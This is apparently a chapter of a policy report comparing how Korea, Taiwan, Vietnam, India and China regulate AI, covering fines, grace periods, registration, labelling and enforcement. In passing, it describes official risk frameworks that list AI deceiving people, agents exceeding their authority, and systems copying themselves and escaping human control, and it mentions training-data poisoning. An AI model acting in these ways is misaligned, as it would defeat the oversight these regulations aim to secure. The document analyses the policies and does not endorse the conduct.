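The period lasts at least until 22 January 2027. Before the law took effect, officials told reporters that they might extend the period, depending on international standards and market conditions. They do not appear to have announced a decision as of early December 2026.

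### What a firm risks by ignoring the law

Nobody outside the ministry knows how likely it is to investigate and punish a firm in a given year. Suppose the chance is one in a thousand during the grace period, because only a serious incident would trigger an investigation, and one in ten afterwards. For a firm that would receive the maximum fine, the expected yearly cost is then:

| What the firm does | During the grace period | Afterwards |
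|---|---|---|
| Fails to tell users about the AI | 30,000 won | 3 million won |
| Omits labels or safeguards, but obeys an order to add them | 0 | 0 |
| Omits labels or safeguards and ignores the order | 30,000 won | 3 million won |

Even after the grace period, the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000. That may still be enough to make firms comply with the simplest duty, adding a notice. If a notice costs a firm 1 million won a year, complying saves money once the yearly chance of the maximum fine is above 3.3 per cent. But if safeguards for high-impact AI require one employee who costs 60 million won a year, a firm certain to receive the maximum fine once a year would still spend less by not complying.

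A firm also has good reason to wait for an order before complying. It pays no fine if it complies when ordered, and with a one-in-ten chance of investigation each year, the wait would average ten years. Korea penalizes workplace deaths much more heavily. Under the law passed in October 2026, a firm with frequent workplace deaths and an operating profit of 100 billion won could be fined 5 billion won, over 160 times the top AI fine.

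Corrective orders can cost a firm more than fines. Cooley notes that the ministry can suspend a service that threatens safety. A chatbot business with yearly revenue of 10 billion won would lose about 830 million won in a month's suspension, nearly 28 times the top fine of 30 million won. But the legal penalty for defying the suspension is another fine of at most 30 million won. The order is a serious threat mainly because few Korean firms would want to defy a ministry that also helps decide who receives chips, research money and contracts.

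Public purchasing may be a better incentive than any of these penalties. Under the act, state agencies must give priority consideration to high-impact products whose makers have assessed the products' effects on fundamental rights. The assessment is otherwise voluntary. A contract that depends on a safety assessment works like the performance conditions that Korea's planners once attached to state support. This incentive would do little to restrain a firm that sells nothing to the state.

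### Amendments and ethics principles in 2026

The first round of amendments took effect on 21 July 2026 and did not tighten firms' duties. 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…'세계 두 번째' 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026) reports that public bodies must now consider AI products first when buying, and that people who have difficulty using AI will get support. 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, adds that the government created a scheme to confirm which products count as AI for public procurement. KLRI's list shows three inserted articles, one on the cost of using AI products and two on research institutes.

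Members of parliament proposed more restrictive changes at the same time. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counts nine bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage models that endanger national security or public safety. Another would make firms set limits in advance on what an AI agent, a system that acts on a user's behalf, may do. A third would add AI that assigns work to employees to the high-impact list. Others would relax the rules, such as by exempting simple photo editing from labelling.

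On 24 August the government published seven non-binding national AI ethics principles, including safety, accountability and transparency. They are based on three values, namely human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity. Lee (2026), in *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity*, quotes an industry official who said that companies obviously had to do these things anyway. If this is true, the principles impose no new burden on firms and change very little.

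On 6 November, the presidential strategy committee decided to amend the AI Basic Act and other existing statutes before writing new ones, except in defence and security, which the act does not cover (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). This should prevent overlapping rules, but it also makes the act's weaknesses more important, because later safety duties will probably depend on the same ministry and perhaps the same fines.

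### AI for 51 million people

The government is spreading AI as quickly as it can while it waits to enforce these duties. Its action plan for 2026 to 2028 relies on AI to revive economic growth and aims to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. ITIF puts the government's AI budget for 2026 at 10.1 trillion won, up from 3.3 trillion in 2025. Part of the money supports the national model programme, whose models need users.

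President Lee Jae-myung promoted the "AI for All" plan in San Francisco in July 2026. According to *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI* (2026), the plan would give every resident a free chatbot with no usage limits and an agent for dealing with public services before the end of the year. Both would run on Korean models.

The service had not opened by early December. 최 (2026), in *李 "무료 반대"…15일 첫선 '모두의 AI' 구독료, 지역화폐로 환급될까*, gives an opening date of about 15 December. The service may not be free. On 1 December Lee told the cabinet that people undervalue free things, and asked for a way to charge without burdening anyone, perhaps by refunding the fee in local currency or issuing vouchers that companies compete for. He also wanted frequent users to receive more benefits, because their use produces training data, and said that the project must not fail.

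Lee's insistence on success is hard to reconcile with enforcement. If the service gives dangerous medical advice in its first months, the science ministry will have to investigate a project that its own minister presented to the cabinet. Even the Korea Economic Institute's broadly favourable article on the plan says that Korea still has to build the capacity to evaluate how such systems affect hiring, credit and public services.

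Other checks are getting lighter too. In November the government exempted AI data centres of up to 50 megawatts outside the capital region from a power grid impact assessment, 박 (2026) reports in *비수도권 50MW 이하 AIDC 전력평가 면제...지원 기준 구체화*. It also plans to spend about 20 billion won on paid AI subscriptions for university students, starting in March 2027, according to 안 (2026) in *내년 3월부터 대학생 생성형 AI 공동구독…미래대응기금 200억 투입*.

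### Enforcement so far

Most of the visible activity under the act has been at the help desk. 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, reports that it had received 461 online enquiries by late September, including 212 about transparency and 117 about whether a system was high-impact. Many firms, then, are at least trying to find out what the law requires. The federation's 19 requests also suggest that large companies expect the AI law to matter eventually, whereas Korean businesses in the 1980s did not expect environmental policy to matter. Some firms favour the current approach. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례*, reports that in October Amazon Web Services called Korea's guidance-first approach a model for other countries.

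The AI incidents of 2026 have so far led to more proposals than enforcement. In January, users of xAI's chatbot Grok could turn ordinary photographs into sexual images. Lee notes in a paper for the Stimson Center that the AI Basic Act would require only a label on such pictures, although a separate law provides for up to five years in prison for making sexual deepfakes with intent to distribute them. According to the bill on dangerous models, introduced in August, powerful new systems had made threats to national security real, and the act had no adequate system for managing them. The committee's November meeting also covered superintelligence and cyber resilience, according to 서울신문's *AI 입법 중복 막는다…정부, 기본법 중심 정비* (2026).

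These proposals have not persuaded the government to slow down. As calls for a slower pace spread in September, it began revising its guidelines on high-impact AI, mainly to reduce confusion in fields such as medicine and transport. According to the headline of 서울신문's *[단독] "AI 늦출 여유 없다"…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026), the official attitude is that there is no room to slow AI.

Korea's privacy regulator has done more to police AI companies. Min calls the Personal Information Protection Act the only law with enough enforcement power to deal with AI. In 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission fined Scatter Lab, the maker of the chatbot Iruda, 103.3 million won for misusing people's private messages. That was over three times the maximum fine under the AI Basic Act. In February 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in Korea on the commission's recommendation.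 But privacy law is of limited use against a model that helps someone write a cyberattack without processing any personal data.

Parliament is also adapting privacy law to help AI developers. 권 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] AI, 안전 검증하면서 혁신으로 나아가야*, explains that an amendment of 20 August 2026 will let them use lawfully collected personal data for AI when anonymised data is not sufficient and the project serves a public need. They will need stronger safeguards and the commission's approval. The commission therefore keeps control over each project, though it will come under pressure to approve them.

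### Symbolic, or only at an early stage?

Min's judgement fits the first year well. The fines are small, nearly all enforcement is on hold, the government has found no domestic service that counts as high-impact, and no one is publicly known to be bound by the frontier duty yet. Min wrote about the September 2025 draft, and the final decree kept the features he criticised most. He also expected a grace period of several years, which is still possible but has not happened.

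The Korea Economic Institute's article takes the opposite view: "Measured by what is actually in force, Korea leads." The European Union has postponed its duties on high-risk uses until December 2027, and the United States has no comparable general law. Korea already imposes duties on frontier developers, and it has a ministry that can issue corrective orders and a safety institute with a legal basis. If a disaster changed the politics, officials could act without waiting for a new statute.

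The act's value for safety depends partly on the AI Safety Institute, which Korea opened in November 2024, six months after hosting the AI Seoul Summit. The act puts the institute under the science ministry and assigns it to analyse risks, develop evaluation methods and cooperate with other countries. ITIF wants parliament to authorise it to test models already in use, track incidents and publish the results, which suggests that its present mandate for such work is weak. The ministry, rather than the institute, can issue orders and fines. The institute could gain influence from accidents, as Korea's pollution officials did, but only if it learns about them, which is less likely during a year without routine inspections.

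I think Min is right about what the law does now, and the other reading is mostly about what the law could become. The first real test will come in January 2027. The minimum grace period ends on 22 January, and the ministry hopes to finish its new high-impact guidelines that month but has allowed itself until the end of June. If the guidelines are late, the ministry will have to either enforce rules it has admitted are unclear or give firms more time. Europe's postponement has made it easier to defend giving them more time.

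## AI rules in Taiwan, Vietnam and India

Korea gave AI companies new duties and then delayed enforcing them. Taiwan, Vietnam and India have limited the burden on companies in other ways. Taiwan's AI law assigns duties to government agencies instead of companies, Vietnam's lets companies classify the risk of their own systems, and India has decided against an AI statute for now.

Vietnamese law requires far more of companies than Taiwanese law does, even though Taiwan's income per head is more than seven times Vietnam's. This suggests that AI safety is not simply a luxury that countries adopt as they get richer.

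| | Taiwan | Vietnam | India |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head, 2025 (rounded) | $38,000 | $5,000 | Under $3,000 |
| Growth target | None as prominent as Vietnam's | At least 10% a year, 2026–2030 | Developed country by 2047 |
| Main instrument | Framework law, in force since January 2026 | AI law, in force since March 2026 | Guidelines, November 2025 |
| Agency in charge | National Science and Technology Council | Ministry of Science and Technology | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology |
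| Does it also promote AI? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New duties on companies | None yet | Classification, labelling, incident reports, more for high-risk AI | None in the guidelines |
| Duties on frontier models as such | None | None | None |

### Taiwan gives the work to agencies

Taiwan's parliament passed its AI Basic Act, a framework law of 20 articles, on 23 December 2025, and the act took effect on 14 January 2026. Its seven principles are sustainability and wellbeing, human autonomy, privacy and data governance, security and safety, transparency, fairness, and accountability. The act has no provisions for enforcing them, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025).

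The act creates no new regulator. Opposition parties, which hold the majority, made the science council the lead authority. Members of the governing party objected that basic laws do not usually name one. The council also promotes AI research and set up a national AI centre in 2023. The Ministry of Digital Affairs took over the drafting in 2025 and writes the risk framework. It has also promised AI firms free computing power and help with data, talent, marketing and funding (*Ministry of Digital Affairs Unveils Major Initiatives to Boost Taiwan's AI Industry*).

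So far the act imposes no obligations on the private sector, and nobody has therefore taken enforcement action under it, according to lawyers at the Taiwanese firm Lee and Li in Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). Under older laws, which still apply, a manufacturer is liable for harm from its product unless it can prove that the product met the safety standards people could reasonably expect. Other victims generally have to prove negligence, which is hard when neither the user nor the developer can explain a model's decision. In 2023 parliament raised the penalties for fraud that uses computer-generated images or voices, and deepfake sexual imagery is a separate crime, as Morrison Foerster note.

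Some of the act's provisions favour developers. Under Article 11, when AI rules conflict with other rules, officials must give priority to new technology and services, as long as they respect the seven principles. Article 17 requires the government to settle who is liable for high-risk AI, but exempts research and development until someone tests the system in real conditions or offers it as a product.

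Agencies, by contrast, have deadlines, which Baker McKenzie lists in a guide to the act. The period for the first deadline began with the parliamentary vote, according to the digital ministry's human rights assessment.

| Due | Task | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Assess AI's effects on children, human rights and gender equality | Published by mid-July at the latest |
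| July 2026 | Assess the risks of AI that the government already uses | No overall results apparently published |
| January 2027 | Adopt rules or internal controls for government use of AI | Not yet due |
| January 2028 | Bring laws and regulations into line with the act | Not yet due |

In May 2026 Premier Cho Jung-tai reminded agencies at all levels of the July deadline (Taipei Times, 2026). Taiwan began its pollution programme with state enterprises, partly because it could instruct them directly. Starting with the government's own AI has the same advantage, but it leaves out nearly all the systems that private banks, employers and hospitals use.

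### Twenty risks and no one in charge of models

Taiwan's digital ministry published its AI risk classification framework on 7 July 2026, having aimed for the first quarter. Tseng and Cheng, in *MODA Establishes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Classification Framework*, stress that it does not directly bind AI outside government. It is meant to help each ministry write rules for its own sector.

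An agency first lists the AI uses in its sector and checks each one against 20 types of risk. It then judges whether the use could seriously harm national security, basic rights, life, property, social order or the environment. It must ignore existing safeguards at this step, so a dangerous use still counts as high-risk even if a law already covers it. Finally, the agency looks for gaps in the existing rules and decides how to fill them.

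For high-risk uses, the agency must require warnings, settle who is liable, and set up remedies, compensation or insurance. It may also demand information from firms or approve systems in advance. It must restrict or ban a use when the AI threatens the kinds of harm named in the act and no available technical measure can control the risk.

The list of risks in the ministry's framework is surprisingly broad for such a light law. It includes AI that deceives people or acquires resources on its own, agents that exceed their authority, and companies or countries that rush out poorly tested systems to get ahead of rivals. But Taiwan divides enforcement by sector. The health ministry can examine a diagnostic tool and the financial regulator can examine a loan model, but one of the framework's examples, a general model that helps someone obtain controlled dangerous materials, doesn't belong to any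 particular sector. According to Chambers, no agency has a leading role in enforcement.

The ministry also tells agencies to consider what they would lose by not adopting AI, and to answer on its form whether each new safeguard might affect innovation. Kim Hak-ryeol, who ran Korea's pilot agency, made a similar argument about factories in 1971. Taiwanese officials at least also have to write down the possible harm, so investigators could later see how they weighed the two.

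The ministry planned to have the regulators for labour, finance, health and education look for risks first. On 23 June the premier's new AI strategy committee chose education, health care, finance and justice as showcases for sovereign AI, Taiwan's Central News Agency reported. Three of the first four regulators therefore oversee fields where the premier wants AI to succeed visibly.

### Vietnam lets firms classify themselves

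Vietnam's AI law, passed in December 2025 and in force since 1 March 2026, closely follows the European Union's AI Act but puts more emphasis on digital sovereignty and domestic capacity, according to Digital Watch's *Vietnam AI Law establishes comprehensive risk based governance framework*. Korea and Taiwan also borrowed their early pollution laws from richer places, so the law's strict wording does not prove that Vietnam intends to enforce it strictly.

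Vietnam's government adopted the main implementing decree, Decree 142, on 30 April, and it took effect the next day. Digital Policy Alert's *Vietnam* dates the start of consultation to 9 February. By comparison, Korea took four years to write an implementing decree for its first pollution law.

According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Vietnam Takes Major Step in AI Governance with New Guiding Decree* (2026), Vietnam's AI law sorts systems into three risk tiers. Officials and firms judge whether a system is high-risk by three criteria: its possible effect on life, health, property, rights or national security; its sector; and the number of people it affects or its links to critical infrastructure. Medium-risk systems are those that might mislead or manipulate users, especially users who do not realise they are dealing with AI. All other systems are low-risk.

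Before deploying a medium- or high-risk system, the provider writes a file on its purpose, data, users and safeguards, then declares the result to the science ministry through a national portal. The portal automatically issues an identification code, so a firm can get its code before any official has read the file. Firms generally do not have to hand over source code, model parameters or raw training data. High-risk systems also need risk management and human oversight, but only some of them need a certificate from an outside body.

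Vietnam's decree excludes certain internal systems, office tools, back-end processing and creative uses. If a bank could call its own loan model internal, Vietnam would have much the same gap as Korea, where a bank can argue that it provides loans rather than AI. The classification also covers finished systems, not the models inside them, according to index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high medium and low*, so a foreign developer does not have to classify a frontier model until it becomes part of a particular system.

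Incident reporting is the strongest part of the Vietnamese rules and applies to AI in every tier. Providers and deployers must report urgent serious incidents within 72 hours and others within five working days, keep the relevant logs, and send a follow-up report within 15 days. Covered incidents include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and disruption of essential services. These reports would give the ministry information that the Korean ministry does not collect through its help desk.

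Vietnam's AI law gives systems already on the market 12 months from its effective date to comply, or 18 months in medicine, education and finance, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Need-to-know aspects ahead of AI law*. The deadlines are therefore March and September 2027. Firms in those three fields probably need more time because their systems are harder to change, but the extension also leaves patients and borrowers unprotected for six months longer. Unlike Korea's grace period, Vietnam's does not cover new products.

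By early June 2026 Vietnam's prime minister had not issued the official list of high-risk systems and the portal had not opened. Firms therefore had a legal duty to notify the ministry but no official way to do it. The penalty for failing to notify is also unclear. Vietnam usually sets the size of fines in separate decrees on administrative violations, and Tilleke & Gibbins mention no amounts in their guide.

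### A growth target of 10 per cent

Vietnam's leaders want the economy to grow by at least 10 per cent a year from 2026 to 2030. In December 2024 the Communist Party's Politburo made science, technology and digital transformation central to its growth plans, and in early 2025 the government gave each province its own growth target. Provincial officials apparently have no such target for AI safety. In China, officials who had targets for growth but not for pollution neglected pollution until Beijing set targets for it.

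The science ministry has a similar conflict. It oversees the AI law, and in 2026 and 2027 it will also set up a national AI development fund and build clusters of AI firms, according to VietnamPlus' *AI law takes effect anchors national governance framework*. If it enforces the law strictly, it may delay the firms it is funding to meet the target.

Vietnamese leaders are relying on technology to reach 10 per cent growth, so they are likely to see a slower rollout of AI as a threat to that growth. Fast growth could in principle make a government more careful. In Jones's second model, with a risk aversion of 2, a country growing at 10 per cent should accept only a third of the extinction risk it would accept at 2 per cent. But this result assumes that the country would grow at 10 per cent even without AI.

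### India relies on older laws

India published its AI guidelines in November 2025, three months before it hosted an international AI summit in New Delhi. The electronics and IT ministry had appointed the drafting committee that July, according to the government's Press Information Bureau (PIB). The same ministry runs the IndiaAI Mission, which pays for computing power and supports startups.

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) rest on seven principles, called sutras: trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. The guidelines adapt these from a framework the central bank wrote for AI in finance. The Indian law firm AZB & Partners (2025) summarises the third sutra as giving responsible innovation priority over cautionary restraint.

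The word "responsible" leaves room for safeguards, and the seventh sutra is about safety. The order of priority still matters when officials do not know whether a system is dangerous. A cautious regulator would ask the developer to test it first, whereas an official who follows the third sutra would normally allow it and act on any harm that appeared. According to AZB & Partners, the ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, said the government had deliberately avoided prescriptive regulation at this stage and would consult widely and strengthen existing laws.

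GKToday's *India Unveils First AI Governance Framework for Responsible Innovation* lists three of India's laws. The Information Technology Act of 2000 covers computer crime and online platforms, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 covers personal data, and the Consumer Protection Act of 2019 lets buyers complain about defective products and poor services. None requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

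India can still use existing law strictly. In February 2026 the IT ministry used the Information Technology Act to make platforms label AI-generated images, sound and video, and cut the deadline for removing unlawful content after an official order to three hours. India regulates what AI systems produce much more firmly than how developers build them. Data protection has moved more slowly. Parliament passed the data protection act in 2023, but the government did not issue the rules until November 2025 and then gave companies 18 months to meet the main duties.

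Courts have to decide how the older laws apply to AI. *AI governance guidelines*, a commentary by the consultancy EY, calls this approach slow but more robust than new and unproven rules, because judges can rely on long-tested common law principles. Indian courts have more than 50 million cases pending, so a person who loses a job because of a faulty hiring model may wait years for a ruling.

### The case for light rules

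All three countries mostly use AI models from foreign companies. Taiwan makes the most advanced AI chips and India has a large software industry, but neither has a leading frontier model developer. American and Chinese developers decide how to train and test those models. If Vietnam required its own tests for frontier models, a developer might not offer its model there, and Vietnamese firms would lose access even though the model would be no safer.

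Specialists are also scarce. Suppose firms in a country deploy 5,000 medium- and high-risk systems a year and an expert needs two days to review each file. Reviewing them all would take 10,000 working days, enough to occupy about 45 full-time experts. Checking one file in ten would need fewer than five. Self-declaration with random checks is a sensible way to use a small staff, if the government carries out the checks and punishes false declarations.

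There is also a case for learning first. Suppose a duty would cost firms $100 million a year and has a 40 per cent chance of preventing $200 million of harm a year. Otherwise it prevents none. If the government imposes the duty at once, it loses $20 million a year on average. If it waits two years, learns whether the duty works and imposes it only if it does, the expected gain over the following eight years is

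0.4 × 8 × ($200 million − $100 million) = $320 million

The gain reaches $320 million only if the government always finds out and always acts. If the chance of that is one in four, the gain falls to $80 million, and at three in four it is $240 million. A reporting duty that raised the chance from one in four to three in four would therefore be worth up to $160 million, far more than most incident reports should cost. So the argument for learning from use supports compulsory reporting. Vietnam has adopted it, while Taiwan's ministry only advises agencies to collect cases and monitor uncertain risks, and India's guidelines cannot require anyone to report.

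India may have another reason for restraint in regulating AI. If officials could withhold approval from AI systems, some might demand bribes, as staff did in the Indian infrastructure agencies that Wade studied. A strict licensing law would then do little for safety. This is a stronger defence of India's choice than the claim that a poor country is too poor to be cautious.

### Imported models, local harm

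The victims of an AI model are often local even when its developer is abroad. The Central News Agency reports that the experts behind Taiwan's three impact assessments, on children, human rights and gender, put deepfakes among the top three risks in each. Developers could reduce the damage by blocking requests to imitate real people. A government that doesn't regulate developers has to catch the fraudsters who use deepfakes instead, many of whom operate from other countries.

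Taiwan has also seen more cyberattacks that use AI. According to the Taiwanese news site Anue, the country's cybersecurity institute said on 3 December 2026 that attackers had been using AI tools since mid-year to scan and attack agencies and companies indiscriminately. The tools make it easier to find weaknesses and leave defenders less time to repair them. This shows that a country can be harmed by models it did not build, but it is weak evidence for imposing duties on local AI firms, since foreign attackers would ignore those duties. Improving defences and putting pressure on the countries where developers are based would probably help more.

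The argument for local duties is much stronger when a local organisation chooses how to use the model. A foreign developer cannot test how a Vietnamese bank combines its model with local credit records, or whether an Indian hospital's staff check its advice. The developer may not know local languages well either. Taiwan's digital ministry is adding about 20 million tokens of Hakka, a minority language, to its public training data so that AI models can handle it better. Until they do, someone in Taiwan has to check whether a medical chatbot gives Hakka speakers sound advice.

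Weak enforcement can also persist, as it did with pollution in Korea and Taiwan. Both eventually tightened enforcement, but this took visible disasters and citizens who could protest and vote. Vietnam has no competitive elections, so its leaders would probably have to tie officials' careers partly to safety, as China's did.

Light rules are easier to strengthen if some officials already have the job of enforcing them, as Korea's pollution officials showed. Vietnam's science ministry could develop a group of such officials if it reads its incident reports. Taiwan has spread enforcement across ministries that are mainly concerned with other matters, and India's AI Safety Institute does research and evaluation but has no power to give companies orders.

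## China's AI rules: what is enforced and what is left voluntary

China requires more of AI companies than Taiwan or India does, and it takes products off the market for breaking its rules. Korea does not appear to have done this under its new law. Nearly all of China's enforcement concerns services for the public and what those services produce. For the dangerous abilities of frontier models, the government relies mostly on guidance, technical standards and company promises. Meanwhile, it wants most of the country to be using AI by 2027.

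### How a chatbot gets its number

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, began by registering recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what people see in a feed. The rules took effect in March 2022 (Cheng and Lim, 2025, *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*). A company has ten working days after launching a service to file details of its algorithm. The 2023 measures on generative AI introduced a more demanding procedure for chatbots, which a company must complete before releasing its product to the public.

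The company first tests its own model, using the method in a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024. Staff check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96 per cent must be acceptable. They then ask the model at least 1,000 questions covering 31 risks, from subversion to discrimination and breaches of privacy, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones. Many of the permitted questions are about Chinese politics, history and culture, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid every sensitive subject.

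The company sends the CAC's provincial office its results, test questions, list of blocked keywords and rules for labelling training data. Provincial officials try out the model and pass the file to Beijing, where the CAC reviews it again and issues a number. If a product only calls a model that has already completed this process, its maker registers with the local office instead. In both cases the product must display the model's name and number, according to the CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (国家网信办, 2026).

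The table combines that notice with two earlier ones carried by the business news site Yicai (第一财经), *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The April figures were calculated by subtraction.

| Total by the end of | April 2026 | June | August | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services filed with the CAC in Beijing | 868 | 988 | 1,112 | 1,245 |
| Products registered with local offices | 530 | 598 | 731 | 955 |

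Beijing approves about two services a day, and that pace has hardly changed, while local registrations rose from 68 in May and June to 224 in September and October. The notices cover only approvals, so outsiders can't tell how many companies fail or give up. But over 1,200 services have completed the procedure, so it is evidently not keeping the industry small.

These requirements apply to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. The 2023 measures exempt models that a company develops or uses but does not offer to the public. A public chatbot that recommends recipes may therefore need a filing number even though an unreleased model that can break into a power grid does not.

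### Labels that travel with the file

Labelling rules became stricter in September 2025. Companies must now put a visible or audible mark on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and embed a machine-readable mark in the file. Platforms must check uploaded files for the embedded mark. If they find it, they tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no embedded mark but the uploader says they used AI, platforms label the content as possibly AI-generated. If they only detect traces of AI, they label it as suspected AI-generated content.

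Korea's labelling duty falls mainly on the firm that provides the AI. China also requires platforms to check content, so a producer who leaves out the mark may still be caught. The check is weakest for content from foreign or home-made tools that add no hidden mark, because the platform then has to rely on detection software, which makes mistakes.

### Fourteen thousand products

In April 2026 the CAC launched a campaign against abuses of AI. The first phase targeted unregistered products, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. Xinhua reported that by early July officials had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, removed over 6 million pieces of content and taken down nine open datasets. The second phase targeted false information, impersonation, violent or vulgar content and harm to children, according to People's Daily Online.

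Fourteen thousand products is about nine times the number on the two registers at the end of June. The figure includes registered products that had broken another rule, and some that may never have needed to register, so it isn't a rate of non-compliance. Still, many companies had evidently been ignoring the rules until officials checked. The totals also measure what officials did, not how much harm they prevented, and provincial offices that report to Beijing have a strong incentive to make them large. As with the campaigns against pollution, the test is whether companies still comply after officials move on to another problem.

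Some of the changes should last. Huawei's app store now checks for registration and labels before it accepts an AI product, so one company can block thousands of offenders, much as Taiwan's state oil company could clean up fuel across the whole island. Beijing's office combines routine patrols with automated screening, and Guangdong's also visits sites and summons companies to reprimand them.

The campaign results list no fines. Under the algorithm rules, a company that refuses to register can be fined only 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000). The 2023 measures set no fines of their own, but they refer officials to other laws and allow them to suspend a service. The largest fines are in the Cybersecurity Law, which since January 2026 has allowed up to 10 million yuan when a company's failure to stop banned content has especially serious consequences. That is about 70 times the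 maximum under Korea's AI Basic Act. For most developers, though, losing access to the app stores would be worse than any of these fines.

Content control can reduce other dangers too. Xinhua reports that MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, blocks attempts to use its models to write viruses and phishing software, and that DeepSeek screens its training data for samples planted to manipulate a model. But a filter on a public chatbot doesn't restrict what people do with a model whose parameters they can download, and many of the best Chinese models can be downloaded.

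### Stronger warnings, same legal status

The CAC's guidance on more extreme dangers has become steadily more explicit. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces it to September 2024, when the first AI safety framework, written under the CAC's guidance, said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. An expert commentary on the regulator's website explained that the principle was meant to protect human survival.

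Version 3.0 of the framework came out in September 2026, in English and Chinese. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports its warning that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" that might exceed human control. So the regulator has described the danger in stronger terms each year, but its legal powers have not kept up, because a company that disregards the framework breaks no law.

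The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents are more specific. Under them, developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final decision. But an instruction to improve is hard to enforce without a minimum level to meet. Chinese standards also allow, but do not require, developers to commission safety assessments from outside bodies.

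China had nearly 200 key AI standards by August 2026, according to a vice minister of industry cited in Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). This count is a poor measure of safety because AI standards also cover matters such as hardware and data formats. It matters more which ones companies must follow. Some national standards are mandatory, such as the one on labelling, while others are only recommended. The chatbot tests became a recommended standard in 2025, but a company that wants a registration number can hardly ignore them. In practice, even a recommended standard binds companies once officials use it to decide who may launch a product.

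In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments written by an industry alliance. They promised, among other things, to have teams attack their own models in search of weaknesses. Outsiders can quote these promises back to a company, but no official can punish it for breaking them.

### AI Plus

The government's demands for adoption are much more precise. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published the AI Plus plan, which covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Its targets are for new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to reach penetration rates above 70 per cent by 2027 and above 90 per cent by 2030. The goal for 2035 is an "intelligent" economy and society.

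The plan also asks for risk monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but sets no figures for them. If Beijing made the adoption figures binding targets, local officials would have a clear reason to promote AI and a much vaguer one to delay it for safety checks. The plan also doesn't define penetration, so a city could probably reach 70 per cent by counting every phone with an AI assistant, whether or not anybody uses it. The figures may therefore exaggerate adoption, just as provincial statistics exaggerated growth.

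AI adoption in China is already well advanced. The vice minister said at the briefing where he gave the number of standards that Chinese manufacturers had largely integrated AI, from research and design to maintenance. Caixin reported in October that a 60-billion-yuan national AI fund had invested in a first batch of projects and that China had more than 6,600 AI companies.

Much of the money comes from local governments. Cheng and Lim find that these governments rely on subsidies, tax breaks and grants to get AI companies to follow national goals, and that they supervise the companies selectively. State investors usually hold minority stakes, which may come with board seats or special shares, and leave daily management to the founders. Government bodies are also customers. If a city has subsidised a developer, owns part of it and uses its software, shutting it down would waste the subsidy,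 reduce the value of the city's stake and disrupt a service the city uses. Cheng and Lim base their account on company documents, contracts and case studies and do not try to measure outcomes, so it is still unknown how often these ties protect a company from punishment.

### The law that was due in 2025

In 2017 the State Council published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan called for a first system of AI laws, ethical norms and policies by 2025. The government has since issued many rules and norms, but Caixin reported that China still had no national AI statute in November 2026.

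For a while, an AI law seemed close. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft AI law to send to the national legislature. The 2025 plan replaced it with a vaguer promise of legislation for AI's "healthy development". Scholars have meanwhile written their own drafts, most recently a group at Zhejiang University in October 2026.

Waiting to legislate is defensible. The legal scholars Weixing Shen and Yun Liu argue that specific rules already address the most urgent problems, such as using data to charge customers different prices, and that softer guidance is adequate for the rest. The CAC can also revise a measure much faster than the legislature can amend a statute. But a single regulator's rules tend to focus on its own concerns. The CAC is responsible for online content, and its AI rules are strongest there.

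Officials repeatedly promised faster work on an AI law in 2026, but none of the four statements below appears to have included a date. The justice minister, He Rong, said in March that the government would speed up research on AI legislation. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, promised on 31 July to accelerate an AI law, according to the technology news site IT Home. A foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting in August that research was accelerating. On 3 November the NDRC's Wang Ruomeng promised to speed up work on a "basic, comprehensive" law, along with safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

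The NDRC is the closest thing China has to a pilot agency. It writes the five-year plans, and the State Council assigned it to coordinate AI Plus. A safety law announced by such an agency will probably also do a good deal to promote the industry, as Korea's does. Wang spoke of laws on data, computing power and algorithms, which the industry wants in order to grow. In July the commission's spokesman began with the industry's successes, including 10 billion downloads of Chinese models, and said AI should develop both fast and steadily.

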